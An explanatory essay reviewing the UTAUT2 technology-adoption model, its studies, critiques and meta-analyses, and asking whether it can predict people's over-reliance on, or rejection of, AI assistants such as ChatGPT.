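# Does the UTAUT2 model of technology adoption predict over-reliance on AI assistants, or their rejection?

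## The adoption model and the meaning of over-reliance

UTAUT2, the 2012 consumer version of the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, is a survey-based model of why people take up a technology and keep using it. It followed a 2003 model of employees and workplace software. Researchers ask people how useful, easy and enjoyable they find a product and whether using it has become a habit, then use the answers to predict how much they will keep using it. They now ask the same questions of people who use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Unlike most earlier products, assistants give advice, and some of it is wrong.

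Two hypothetical neighbours in their seventies, Joan and Peter, each ask the same assistant about ten questions a day, on things like bus times, recipes, a pension form and whether a new pill is safe to take with an old one. Joan rings the pharmacist about the pills and checks the pension rule on the government's website before she signs anything. Peter does what the assistant suggests. Measured by the number of questions they ask, their use is the same. Most of the answers are right, so on most days their results are the same too, but when the assistant is wrong about the pills, Peter takes them without checking.

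Peter's mistake is over-reliance, which means accepting an assistant's answer when it is wrong. The opposite mistake, under-reliance, is rejecting an answer when it is right. The beliefs that predict how often Joan and Peter use the assistant may not predict which mistake each of them will make.

### From eight models to UTAUT2

By 2003, information systems researchers had many theories of technology acceptance but no agreement on which to use. Britto (2026) recounts in *A Decision Framework for Selecting Technology Acceptance and Use Models* that they tended to pick constructs from several models or stay with a favourite and ignore the rest. Viswanath Venkatesh and three co-authors tested eight of the models against one another and merged them. One was the theory of reasoned action, from social psychology, which holds that people act on intentions formed by their attitudes and by what others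 expect of them. The theory of planned behaviour added whether people feel able to act. The technology acceptance model used just two beliefs about a system, that it is useful and that it is easy to use. The other five were a hybrid of the planned behaviour and technology acceptance models, a model of personal computer use, a motivational model, the theory of how innovations diffuse, and social cognitive theory.

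Much of the merging combined constructs that meant nearly the same thing. Performance expectancy, the first of UTAUT's four predictors, combines five older constructs: perceived usefulness, extrinsic motivation, job fit, relative advantage and outcome expectations. Marikyan and Papagiannidis (2023), in *Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology*, also trace effort expectancy, social influence and facilitating conditions to similar sets of older constructs.

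UTAUT described employees, some of whom could not choose the software they used. Consumers choose and pay for their technology, and may use it for fun, so Venkatesh, Thong and Xu (2012), in *Consumer Acceptance and Use of Information Technology*, added hedonic motivation and price value to the model. They also added habit, because UTAUT treated use as the product of conscious intention, and critics of this family of models had pointed out that people often use their devices without forming an intention to do so.

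The table gives all seven predictors. The sample items come from the 2012 questionnaire, but refer to "the assistant" instead of mobile internet. Respondents rate each item on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

| Predictor | What it measures | Sample item, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | How much a person believes the assistant will help them do things | "Using the assistant helps me accomplish things more quickly." |
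| Effort expectancy | How easy a person believes the assistant is to use | "Learning how to use the assistant is easy for me." |
| Social influence | How far a person thinks that people who matter to them want them to use it | "People who are important to me think that I should use the assistant." |
| Facilitating conditions | The resources and help a person believes they have for using it | "I can get help from others when I have difficulties using the assistant." |
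| Hedonic motivation | The fun or pleasure of using it | "Using the assistant is fun." |
| Price value | The perceived balance between the benefits and the money cost | "The assistant is a good value for the money." |
| Habit | How far a person uses it automatically because of past learning | "The use of the assistant has become a habit for me." |

UTAUT2 measures habit by self-report, so the score reflects how automatic people believe their use to be rather than observed behavior. Habit differs from experience, which in this model means only the time since a person first used the product. Three months after installing an assistant, one person may open it without thinking, while another may still have to remember that it is there.

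### The two equations

UTAUT2 predicts both the use of a technology and behavioural intention, which is a person's stated plan to use or keep using it ("I intend to continue using the assistant in the future").

Behavioural intention = (b1 × performance expectancy) + (b2 × effort expectancy) + (b3 × social influence) + (b4 × facilitating conditions) + (b5 × hedonic motivation) + (b6 × price value) + (b7 × habit) + remainder

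Use = (c1 × behavioural intention) + (c2 × habit) + (c3 × facilitating conditions) + remainder

UTAUT2 measures use by frequency, so Joan and Peter would give the same answers. In the 2012 questionnaire, people rated how often they did each of six things on their phones, such as browsing websites and reading e-mail, from "never" to "many times per day".

Two predictors, facilitating conditions and habit, appear in both equations. Facilitating conditions are in both because a person without a decent connection, or without anyone to ask for help, may neither plan to use the product nor manage to use it. Habit is in both because psychologists disagree about how it works, and Venkatesh and colleagues allowed for both accounts. Their example is a commuter who checks e-mail on entering a subway car. In one account, repetition has left her with a stored intention that the subway car triggers, while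 in the other, the subway car triggers the action directly, without any intention.

The b's and c's are path coefficients, each an estimate of the strength of one link. To make them comparable, researchers convert every score to a common unit, the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the group's average. Suppose the coefficient from habit to intention (b7) is 0.30. Then two people who differ by one unit on habit, and not at all on the other six predictors, will differ on average by 0.30 of a unit in intention. A coefficient of zero means that, with the other predictors held equal, knowing the habit score does not improve the prediction. Links in a row multiply. If intention to use (c1) is 0.40 and the direct link from habit to use (c2) is 0.20, habit's total effect on use is 0.20 + (0.30 × 0.40), or 0.32. (These numbers are invented for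 the arithmetic.)

Variance explained measures how well a whole equation predicts an outcome, such as people's intention to use a technology. The baseline is to guess the group's average for everyone, square each miss and add up the squares. Variance explained is the percentage by which the model's predictions reduce that total. It is 0 percent if they do no better than the average and 100 percent if they are exactly right for everyone. The 2003 model explained about 70 percent of the variance in employees' intentions and about 50 percent in their use. Those figures are high for research on behaviour, but they sound a little better than they are. Because the misses are squared, a model that explains 70 percent of the variance still leaves a typical miss about 55 percent as large as the baseline's (the square root of 0.30 is about 0.55).

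A moderator is a characteristic that changes the size of a coefficient. If habit's coefficient were 0.20 among thirty-year-olds and 0.45 among seventy-year-olds, age would moderate the effect of habit. The equation represents this with an extra term, habit multiplied by age. UTAUT2's three moderators are age, gender and experience. UTAUT had a fourth, whether use was voluntary, which Venkatesh and colleagues dropped in 2012 because consumer use nearly always is. Some of their predictions apply directly to people like Joan and Peter. They expected habit to have the largest effect among older men who had used a technology for a long time, arguing that older people rely more on automatic processing and that men pay less attention to changes of detail around them. They expected help and resources to have the largest effect among older women who were new to the technology.

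### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

Another line of research concerned autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers. These machines were usually already in place, and researchers wanted to know whether operators relied on them too much or too little.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined the terms the field uses. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads people to stop monitoring it properly or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, and they found that false alarms commonly cause it. When a fault is rare, even an accurate alarm can produce more false alarms than true ones. If one flight in a thousand has a certain fault, and the alarm catches it every time but also sounds on 1 percent of healthy flights, crews will hear about ten false alarms for every true one, and some will learn to ignore it. Parasuraman and Riley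 also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without regard for the people left to run it, and so encourage both misuse and disuse. They found that trust, workload and risk can all influence whether people use automation, but that use is hard to predict because the factors interact and individuals differ so much.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) opens with examples of over-reliance on automation and of its rejection. Pilots trusted an autopilot and failed to take over while it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, and it ran aground. Operators in paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of using them.

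Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose, and they treat reliance as a behaviour. They link the two through a sequence that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, which they took from Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein's theory of reasoned action. UTAUT2 also draws on that theory, but it goes from beliefs to intention without a separate step for attitude. Other factors can interfere at each step. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

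Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short. Lee and See added two properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how sharply trust responds to differences in capability. A person who trusts an assistant almost equally whether it is right half the time or nearly always has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust is tied to the particular function and moment. Joan, for example, might trust the assistant on recipes but doubt it on pills. Calibrated trust therefore has to vary with the task.

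An experiment described in Lee and See's review complicates the use of questionnaires to identify people who over-rely on automation. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman measured people's general tendency to trust automation with a "complacency" scale, then had them monitor an automated system that sometimes failed. When the system's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4 percent of the failures and low scorers detected 18.7 percent. Lee and See speculate that more trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using. This is only one experiment, but it shows that people who generally trust automation more can miss fewer of its failures.

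Users also don't always base their trust on a system's record. In a study cited in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), several participants thought a chatbot was more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". A fluent wrong answer can sound as reasonable as a right one.

### Four outcomes and two rates

An answer is right or wrong, and a person accepts or rejects it. That gives four cells.

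| | Person accepts it | Person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Answer is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Two rates follow from the table:

Over-reliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

Under-reliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

Suppose three neighbours, Joan, Peter and Walter, each receive the same 100 answers from an assistant, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Walter's mood determines whether he believes the assistant.

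| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Under-reliance rate | Over-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter | 80 | 20 | 100 | 0% | 100% |
| Joan | 76 | 4 | 80 | 5% | 20% |
| Walter | 64 | 16 | 80 | 20% | 80% |

Joan and Walter accept the same number of answers, but Walter accepts four times as many wrong ones. This is why Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, object to measuring appropriate reliance by the "agreement fraction", the share of advice people follow. Eight of the 22 studies in their review report it. They also object to using trust ratings as a measure, since people can express high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them.

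The rates describe a person's behavior, but the harm also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If Peter switches to a better assistant, with 5 wrong answers in 100, his over-reliance rate is still 100 percent, but the number of errors he accepts drops from 20 to 5. If the assistant happens to make no mistakes for a month, his over-reliance rate for that month cannot be calculated, which is one reason experimenters plant errors.

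A person can accept wrong advice without relying on it. Peter may have believed the wrong thing about his pills before he asked, in which case the assistant only agreed with him. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 of the 22, deal with this by having people answer first, then showing them the advice, then letting them revise. Researchers can then look only at the cases where person and machine disagreed, and measure how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice and how often people who started out right kept their answer despite bad advice. These measures are better, but they need a first answer on record, and outside a laboratory hardly anyone writes down an opinion before asking a chatbot.

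The four cells are even harder to apply to conversation. A reply may be partly false, and a user may accept its advice but doubt the reason given for it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that measures built for a single accept-or-reject decision fail when influence builds over many turns. Their recommendations include tracking whether people click on sources and ask follow-up questions. This would add information about verification, meaning checking an answer against another source before acting on it, which the four cells don't record. When the assistant is right, Joan, who checked, and Peter, who didn't, are in the same cell. This is why, according to *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), measures of outcome alone cannot separate considered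 reliance from blind compliance.

### Adoption, trust, reliance and dependence

UTAUT2 sets out to predict adoption, which means taking up a technology and continuing to use it. Trust is an attitude towards the technology, while reliance is what a person does with a given piece of advice. The three often occur together, and people tend to conflate them in everyday speech, but an employee can use an assistant daily because the firm requires it and still trust it very little. Someone in a hurry can act on an answer they half doubt because checking it would take ten minutes.

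Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgment in a single instance, from overdependence, in which a person regularly substitutes the system for their own judgment and learning. Either can occur without the other. A first-time user who follows one bad answer has over-relied but is not dependent. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) describes software engineers who come close to the reverse case. Most rejected the idea of deploying AI-written code without review, but they increasingly turned to language models for information they might once have sought from documentation or a colleague.

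The surveys don't always measure these ideas separately. Venkatesh and colleagues wrote four items for habit and dropped one after testing. One of the remaining three is about whether use has become a habit. The other two are "I am addicted to using mobile Internet" and "I must use mobile Internet", so a high habit score may also reflect dependence.

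## The 2012 Hong Kong study that produced UTAUT2

Venkatesh and colleagues tested UTAUT2 on people in Hong Kong who used the internet on their mobile phones. For four weeks they ran a banner advertisement on a web portal where residents filed tax returns and renewed driving licences, and they entered everyone who answered into a prize draw. Respondents had to give a phone number and an identity card number so that the researchers could remove anyone who answered twice. The researchers received 4,127 valid replies. Four months later they asked the same people how often they used their phones for text messages, picture messages, ringtone and logo downloads, simple games, websites and e-mail. Of the 2,220 who replied, 708 had never used mobile internet and so could not answer questions about habit. The remaining 1,512 people, 601 of them women, had a mean age of about 31 and an average of two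 years' experience with mobile internet.

Excluding those 708 people made sense for a study of habit, but it limits what we can learn about rejection from the results. Everyone in the final sample was already a user, so the coefficients describe why some users use a product more than others. A study like this would also exclude someone who distrusts AI assistants and has never opened one.

The four-month gap was a precaution against the tendency of some people to tick "agree" more readily than others, whatever the question. If a researcher asks about usefulness, intention and use on the same afternoon, that tendency alone will make the answers rise and fall together. Straub and Burton-Jones (2007), in *Veni, Vidi, Vici*, had warned that nobody had properly tested for this bias in work on the technology acceptance model, and that the model's links might be artefacts of the method. Venkatesh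 and colleagues ran two statistical checks and found little sign of it. In one, the bias accounted for less than 2 percent of the variance in people's answers, against about 70 percent for the things the items were meant to measure. But the gap protects only the equation for use, because people reported their intentions in the same sitting as their habits and beliefs. The researchers also had no phone records to check people's reports of their use.

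### Two sets of percentages

The researchers estimated the older UTAUT and the new UTAUT2, each with and without interaction terms for age, gender and experience.

| Variance explained | UTAUT, direct effects only | UTAUT2, direct effects only | UTAUT with interactions | UTAUT2 with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | 35% | 44% | 56% | 74% |
| Use | 26% | 35% | 40% | 52% |

People who cite the study usually give 74 and 52 percent, the figures for the versions with interactions, which are the only ones the abstract reports. It is reasonable to prefer these figures because the moderators are part of the theory, so a version without them is incomplete. They are also the figures to compare with those from the 2003 study of employees, which were about as high.

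Adding terms to an equation never worsens its fit to the sample used to estimate it, and the equation for intention gained more than forty terms. Correcting for this makes little difference with 1,512 people. After the correction, the equation for use still explains 52 percent of the variance.

If a later study leaves out the moderators, the right comparison is with the 2012 model without interactions, which explained 44 percent of the variance in intention and 35 percent in use, rather than with the 74 percent for intention that included them. At 35 percent, the typical error in predicting use is about 81 percent as large as if one had guessed the average for everybody. Without interactions, the three new predictors and a new link from facilitating conditions to intention raised the variance explained by nine points for both intention and use. The interactions then added 30 points for intention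 and 17 for use.

### Habit ahead of usefulness

The coefficients people quote come from UTAUT2 with direct effects only. The last column combines the direct and indirect links, and its coefficient for the effect of intention on use is 0.33.

| Predictor | Link to intention | Direct link to use | Total effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Hedonic motivation | 0.23 | none | 0.08 |
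| Performance expectancy | 0.21 | none | 0.07 |
| Effort expectancy | 0.16 | none | 0.05 |
| Facilitating conditions | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Social influence | 0.14 | none | 0.05 |
| Price value | 0.14 | none | 0.05 |

Habit's total effect on use is about five times that of performance expectancy. Venkatesh and colleagues also called enjoyment a more important driver than performance expectancy outside organisations, but 0.23 against 0.21 is a small difference on which to base that ranking.

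Habit also has an advantage over the other predictors. Someone who browsed the web on their phone every day at the first survey would probably have called it a habit, and would probably still have been doing it four months later. The researchers did not ask about use in the first survey, so nobody can tell how much of habit's coefficient reflects automatic behaviour and how much reflects people continuing to do what they already did.

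When the interactions are added, performance expectancy's link to intention falls from 0.21 to 0.03, enjoyment's from 0.23 to 0.03, and intention's link to use from 0.33 to 0.08. The researchers centred the scores on their averages, so each of these coefficients now describes a person who is average in age, gender and experience, while the interaction terms capture the differences between groups. The drop therefore doesn't mean that usefulness and enjoyment stopped mattering. The habit coefficient of 0.32 and the 74 percent figure come from different equations, so citing them together wrongly presents them as results of one model.

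### Stored intentions, automatic responses and older men

Venkatesh and colleagues call their two accounts of habit the instant activation perspective (a stored intention) and the habit/automaticity perspective (a direct response to a cue). The difference matters most to someone who wants to break a habit. Suppose Peter's daughter wants him to stop asking the assistant about his pills. If he has a stored intention ("I ask it about medicines"), she could try to change the belief behind it, perhaps by showing him a few wrong answers about medicines. If opening the pill box directly triggers the question, his beliefs have little effect, and she might do better to move the tablet computer out of the kitchen. Venkatesh and colleagues suggested both kinds of remedy for future research but did not test them.

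They concluded from the two positive coefficients that both processes were at work. The direct link from habit to use is decent evidence that something bypasses stated plans. The link to intention is weaker evidence of a stored intention, because people who like a product tend to use it habitually and also to say that they plan to keep using it.

Their prediction about older, experienced men assumes that a habit lasts only while a person treats their surroundings as unchanged. Phones and apps change all the time, so a person who notices the changes will rely less on habit. They reported that the data supported the prediction for both intention and use. The evidence includes plots and analyses of separate subgroups, which they summarised without giving a coefficient for older men. They also found that intention predicted use less well among more experienced people, as expected if habit gradually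 replaces planning.

But "older" is relative in a sample with a mean age of about 31, where a man of 45 is well above average. The researchers entered age in years, so the model estimates how habit's effect changes with each year of age among the respondents. The argument for the prediction, however, rests on psychological research into ageing, memory and automatic processing. Applying the result to Peter, who is in his seventies, means extrapolating some forty years beyond the average respondent's age. Venkatesh and colleagues cautioned that the findings might not apply to people who are "significantly older".

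*The role of trust and habit in the adoption of mHealth* reports UTAUT2 results for mobile health services among people in Hong Kong who really were older. Habit's coefficient was 0.51. The coefficients for performance expectancy, effort expectancy, social influence, hedonic motivation and price value were all below 0.10, and none was statistically significant. These results roughly fit the 2012 prediction, but they might also occur if habit simply matters more for health services. We can't tell which explanation is right without younger people's answers to the same questions.

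It is also unclear what the habit score measures, because two of its three items concern addiction and compulsion. Venkatesh and colleagues dropped a fourth item, "Using mobile Internet has become natural to me." They had a sound statistical reason, since answers to it did not group cleanly with answers to the others, but it was one of the two items closest to their own definition of habit. Plenty of people open a weather app every morning without thinking and without feeling compelled to, and they would get a middling score on the remaining items. One of those items, "I must use mobile Internet," is also close to an item for intention, "I will always try to use mobile Internet in my daily life." The two sets of answers separated in the statistical tests, but some of the 0.32 may come from the similar wording.

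### The critics of 2007

Venkatesh and colleagues added habit with particular critics in mind. In 2007 the *Journal of the Association for Information Systems* devoted a special issue to the technology acceptance model, an ancestor of UTAUT built on two beliefs. Researchers had by then been testing and extending that model for nearly two decades.

Benbasat and Barki (2007), in *Quo vadis, TAM?*, thought much of this work had produced an illusion of progress. Study after study confirmed that people use systems they believe are useful, but hardly anyone tried to find out what makes a system useful. When researchers did extend the model, they tended to explain one set of beliefs with another, such as trust or computer anxiety, which gave designers little to act on. Benbasat and Barki also thought UTAUT had brought the field almost back to where it began, because adding social influence and facilitating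 conditions to the two original beliefs gives something very like the theory of planned behaviour.

Benbasat and Barki also objected that researchers measured the outcome, use, as an amount or a frequency, which missed what people do around a system, such as learning it, adapting to it and finding new purposes for it. They wanted usefulness measured by more than opinion, so that researchers could identify systems that are "objectively" useful as well as popular. They were writing about office software and online shops, but the point applies with more force to a product that gives advice, because Peter could give his assistant the highest rating for usefulness in the same week that it makes a mistake about his pills.

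Richard Bagozzi made a more psychological criticism in *The Legacy of the Technology Acceptance Model and a Proposal for a Paradigm Shift* (2007). He thought that researchers had too readily accepted that intention leads to behaviour. People can fail to act on an intention, or change their minds when they meet obstacles, and the models largely ignored the self-control needed to follow through. They also treated using a system as an end in itself, although people normally use one to get something else done. He thought the models paid too little attention to emotion and group life as well.

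Venkatesh, Davis and Morris, who had helped build the model, replied in the same issue with *Dead Or Alive?* (2007). They judged that the field had made "excellent progress", but they too called for theories from outside social psychology and for research on interventions. UTAUT2 partly answered that call. The 2012 paper cites Bagozzi, and Benbasat and Barki, as critics who had asked for new mechanisms, and offers habit as one.

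UTAUT2 reasonably addressed one part of the criticism. Benbasat and Barki had noted that even the theory of planned behaviour, which they wanted the field to return to, left out emotions and habits. UTAUT2 includes enjoyment and habit, and habit was its strongest predictor. So it is no longer fair to describe the model as one in which people weigh advantages and disadvantages and then act. The beliefs it measures also don't have to be well founded. A person who wrongly thinks an assistant is useful will score just as high on performance expectancy as someone who has checked that it is.

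Deliberation remains in other parts of the model, though. Venkatesh and colleagues define price value as a "cognitive tradeoff" between benefits and cost. Enjoyment affects use only through intention, as if people who enjoy a product first decide to use it more. Someone who plans to ask a chatbot one question but is still chatting an hour later does not fit that path very well. Habit would have to account for that use.

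UTAUT2 changed much less about measurement. It still measures usefulness by what people report and use by frequency, although it covers six services and so captures variety too. Venkatesh and colleagues acknowledged these limits and recommended objective records of use and experiments that manipulate the predictors. Either would have improved the forecast of how often people use a product, but the model would still leave out what they do with an answer. Accepting answers without thought can surely become a habit too, but the questionnaire measures only the habit of using the product.

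### What later researchers left out

The field had asked for habit but then made little use of it. Tamilmani, Rana and Dwivedi (2018), in *Use of 'Habit' is Not a Habit in Understanding Individual Technology Adoption*, examined 66 empirical studies based on UTAUT2 and found that 43 had left habit out, 28 of them without giving a reason. Most of the others explained that the technology was too new for anyone to have formed a habit, which is reasonable for mobile payments in their first years. One study of mobile banking left out both habit and enjoyment on the grounds that they were not directly related to its subject.

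When researchers did include habit, it generally predicted both intention and use. Tamilmani and colleagues found an average coefficient of 0.276 from habit to intention across 18 studies, and 0.273 from habit to use across 13. Both are close to the Hong Kong figures. Habit failed to predict intention in three studies. Two of these looked at learning software that students had to use, and neither found a link from habit to use. Tamilmani and colleagues suggest that the students were responding to compulsion and social pressure instead.

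The age prediction did less well. The pooled estimate of how much age changes the link between habit and intention was 0.04, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The same was true of age's effect on the link between habit and use, and of gender's effect on both links. This is only weak evidence of a failed replication, because just two studies, with 827 people between them, had tested age. They also tested age and gender separately, whereas Venkatesh and colleagues had predicted a combined effect, with habit strongest among people who are older, male and experienced. The prediction could be true of that group and still hardly show up in an average across everyone.

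The same three researchers later pooled 60 studies to cover every link in the model in *A Meta-Analytic Evaluation of UTAUT2* (Tamilmani, Rana and Dwivedi, 2020). They could not pool the moderators because too few researchers had tested them.

| Link | Hong Kong, 2012 | Pooled average | Studies | Not significant in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to use | 0.33 | 0.38 | 21 | 0 |
| Habit to intention | 0.32 | 0.28 | 18 | 3 |
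| Habit to use | 0.24 | 0.27 | 13 | 2 |
| Performance expectancy to intention | 0.21 | 0.25 | 50 | 5 |
| Hedonic motivation to intention | 0.23 | 0.25 | 33 | 4 |
| Price value to intention | 0.14 | 0.13 | 20 | 10 |
| Effort expectancy to intention | 0.16 | 0.10 | 46 | 20 |

Results varied widely among the studies behind these averages, with estimates of the link from habit to use ranging from −0.13 to 0.68. Ease of use is the weakest predictor in the table, even though researchers tested it almost as often as usefulness. Price value tended to drop out of the model when people thought of the product as free, and many people get their AI assistant for free.

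Only 21 of the 60 studies measured use, and 37 measured intention but not use. Two came closest to measuring whether the technology benefited its users. One examined whether users of a career networking site got a job offer, and the other examined how long job seekers stayed unemployed.

*Meta-Analysis of the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT)*, by Blut, Chong and colleagues, was much larger, covering 1,935 samples and 737,112 users. Venkatesh was one of the four authors, yet they concluded that researchers had not replicated UTAUT faithfully enough to show how robust it is, largely because so many had dropped the moderators. They agreed in principle with people who wanted the field to stop using the theory in its current form, and proposed extending it with four more predictors: how compatible a technology is with what people already do, users' education, their personal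 innovativeness and the technology's cost.

Other researchers had been adding their own predictors for years, most often trust. Tamilmani and colleagues counted 13 tests of whether trust predicts intention in an extended UTAUT2, and in 12 of them it did. In the Hong Kong study of older adults and mobile health, trust had a coefficient of 0.16, compared with 0.57 for habit in the same version of the model. In all of this work, a higher trust score counts in favour of adoption, but the score doesn't measure whether the product deserves that trust.

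## Surveys of people who use ChatGPT and similar assistants

Researchers have published hundreds of surveys on why students accept generative AI, most of them built on UTAUT, UTAUT2 or the technology acceptance model. *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* (2026), a meta-analysis posted in July, pools this year's studies that use the same statistical method. The search returned 151 records, of which 119 qualified. Each of the six links in the analysis draws on 11 to 20 studies and up to 10,819 respondents.

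The average coefficients are similar to those for earlier technologies. Performance expectancy predicts intention to use the technology (0.33), as do effort expectancy and social influence (0.21 each), and intention predicts use (0.52). Students' general attitude to the technology, which UTAUT2 leaves out, predicts intention better than any of the specific beliefs (0.58). All of these coefficients are statistically significant, and dropping any single study changes them little.

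The results behind these averages vary from study to study, though, and between 80 and 99 percent of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance in who happened to answer. This share, called I-squared, doesn't show how large the differences are. If every study had an enormous sample, chance would play almost no part, and I-squared would be high even if the results differed only slightly.

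A prediction interval gives a range for the true coefficient in the next setting someone studies. This is more informative than the more familiar confidence interval, which gives a range only for the average (0.25 to 0.41 for performance expectancy). Suppose researchers know almost exactly that the average coefficient for ease of use is 0.21, but the true value varies between universities with a standard deviation of 0.15 (an invented figure). About 95 percent of universities would then have a coefficient between −0.08 and 0.50. A university could therefore be sure that ease of use matters on average without knowing whether it matters to its own students.

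In the meta-analysis, the prediction interval included zero for four of the six links. Part of the variation is regional. Effort expectancy (expected ease of use) had a coefficient of 0.09 in Chinese samples and 0.29 elsewhere, so the worldwide figure of 0.21 would be a poor guide for planning a training course in Shanghai. Performance expectancy was also weaker in China (0.27 against 0.37), while social influence was stronger (0.25 against 0.17).

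### From intention to use

*Determinants of Health Care Technology Adoption* (Thanthrige, 2025) pooled 35 UTAUT studies of health technology, with 20,723 participants, and found that intention predicted use much more weakly, with a coefficient of 0.199. Performance expectancy (0.304) and effort expectancy (0.177) still predicted intention about as well as they do for generative AI. If intention were the only predictor, a coefficient of 0.52 would explain about 27 percent of the variance in use, and 0.199 only about 4 percent.

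One plausible reason is that many things can stop people from acting on their intentions in health care. The studies covered electronic health records, telemedicine and health apps. A nurse can't use a records system that the hospital hasn't installed, and a patient who intends to try a video consultation may stay well all year. A student can act on an intention to use ChatGPT in seconds. But the two figures also come from different collections of studies, with different survey questions about use, and Thanthrige's results varied almost as much as those for generative AI. Thanthrige also ran no formal test for publication bias, so the true health figure may be even lower.

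### Five surveys that disagree

Conrad and Nuebel (2025), in *Learners’ Acceptance of ChatGPT in School*, surveyed 506 final-year students in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, with an average age of 18.5. Küçük and Çalışkan (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence adoption among Generation Z students in Turkish higher education*, surveyed 346 undergraduates at one large public university. Two other studies applied UTAUT2 to students: *Understanding ChatGPT Adoption among Higher Education Students in Punjab, India* (2025), with 313 students, and *What Factors Affect the Adoption Intention and Actual Use of ChatGPT* (2025), with 361 students in Pakistan. Calefato, Pajonk and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use*, surveyed 154 software developers at small and medium-sized Italian firms.

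The table gives each predictor's link to intention.

| Sample | Performance expectancy | Effort expectancy | Habit | Hedonic motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German school students | 0.39 | 0.05, not significant | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Turkish undergraduates | 0.21 | 0.13, not significant | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Students in Punjab, India | Positive | Not significant | Positive | Positive |
| Students in Pakistan | Positive | Positive | Negative | Positive |
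| Italian developers | 0.48 | 0.22 | Left out | 0.24 |

Usefulness and enjoyment predict intention to use AI assistants in all five samples, though enjoyment is the strongest predictor in Turkey and the third strongest in Germany. Ease of use predicts intention in only two samples. Habit ranges from a strong positive predictor to a negative one.

Küçük and Çalışkan suggest a ceiling effect for ease of use. Anyone who can type a sentence can use ChatGPT, so everyone rates it as easy, and a score that doesn't vary can't predict anything. This is reasonable, but their data count against it. The three items on ease averaged between 3.9 and 4.0 on a five-point scale, with standard deviations of about 0.9 to 1.0. Enjoyment was at least as close to any ceiling, with items averaging 4.06 and a similar spread, yet it was the strongest predictor in the study.

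On its own, ease of use predicted intention about as well as enjoyment and usefulness did, with a correlation of 0.70, against 0.72 for enjoyment and 0.70 for usefulness. Their path coefficients differ because each measures what a predictor adds when the others are held constant. Students who found the tools easy to use also tended to find them useful (a correlation of 0.76), enjoyable (0.70) and well supported (0.76), so ease adds little to the prediction once those three are included.

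Overlap of this kind would also explain why the German, Turkish and Italian models account for almost the same share of the variance in intention (64.5, 66.2 and 64.7 percent), even though their coefficients differ and the Italian model has only four predictors. If the beliefs largely reflect one general liking for the technology, several different combinations of them will predict intention about equally well, and small differences between samples will determine which belief appears to matter most. The newer surveys explain far more of the variance than the 44 percent that UTAUT2 explained in Hong Kong without moderators. Küçük and Çalışkan describe their 66.2 percent as modestly below the 74 percent from Hong Kong, but that figure includes the moderators, which they left out.

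Some of the disagreement may also come from imprecise estimates. The 95 percent confidence interval for ease in the Turkish study runs from −0.12 to 0.34, which includes zero, the meta-analysis's average of 0.21 and the Italian figure of 0.22. Its non-significant result therefore leaves open whether ease mattered. The German estimate is more precise, with an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.12, so ease probably did matter less to those students than in the average study.

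National culture is a less convincing explanation for the differing results. Küçük and Çalışkan link the importance of enjoyment to Turkey's collectivist culture, but one would also expect social influence to matter in such a culture, and its coefficient was 0.01. The samples from Punjab and Pakistan gave different results for both ease of use and habit, even though the regions are neighbours.

### Habit, and whether use stayed deliberate

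The main evidence that people can use an assistant regularly without forming a habit comes from the Italian developers. Before their larger survey, Calefato and colleagues spent six months at the software company Apuliasoft, which neither required nor promoted AI tools. At the end, 17 developers filled in a questionnaire that included all seven UTAUT2 predictors. Habit had the lowest average, at 2.98 out of 5, and developers had said in interviews that they chose when to use the tools according to the task. Calefato and colleagues concluded that use had remained a conscious choice, and left habit out of the survey of 154.

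The answers are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. Of the 17 developers, 59 percent agreed that using the tool had become a habit, and 41 percent agreed that they tended to use it automatically. The average was low partly because 59 percent disagreed with a third item, about feeling strange without the tool. Like two of the 2012 items, it measures something closer to dependence than to automatic use. Most used AI at least several times a week. It seems that many had a routine, few felt they couldn't do without the tool, and some still decided case by case whether to use it.

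Calefato and colleagues also had a theoretical reason for dropping habit, because one model of continued use treats it as a result of using a product rather than a cause. Their statistical reason is weaker. Habit's correlation with intention in the pilot was only 0.17, but with 17 people a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. Ease and enjoyment had even lower correlations in the pilot, −0.03 and −0.08, but Calefato and colleagues kept both. Both predicted intention in the larger survey, and habit might have too. Leaving habit out may also have raised the other predictors' coefficients, since these could then include effects shared with habit. This could partly explain why ease mattered in Italy but not in Germany.

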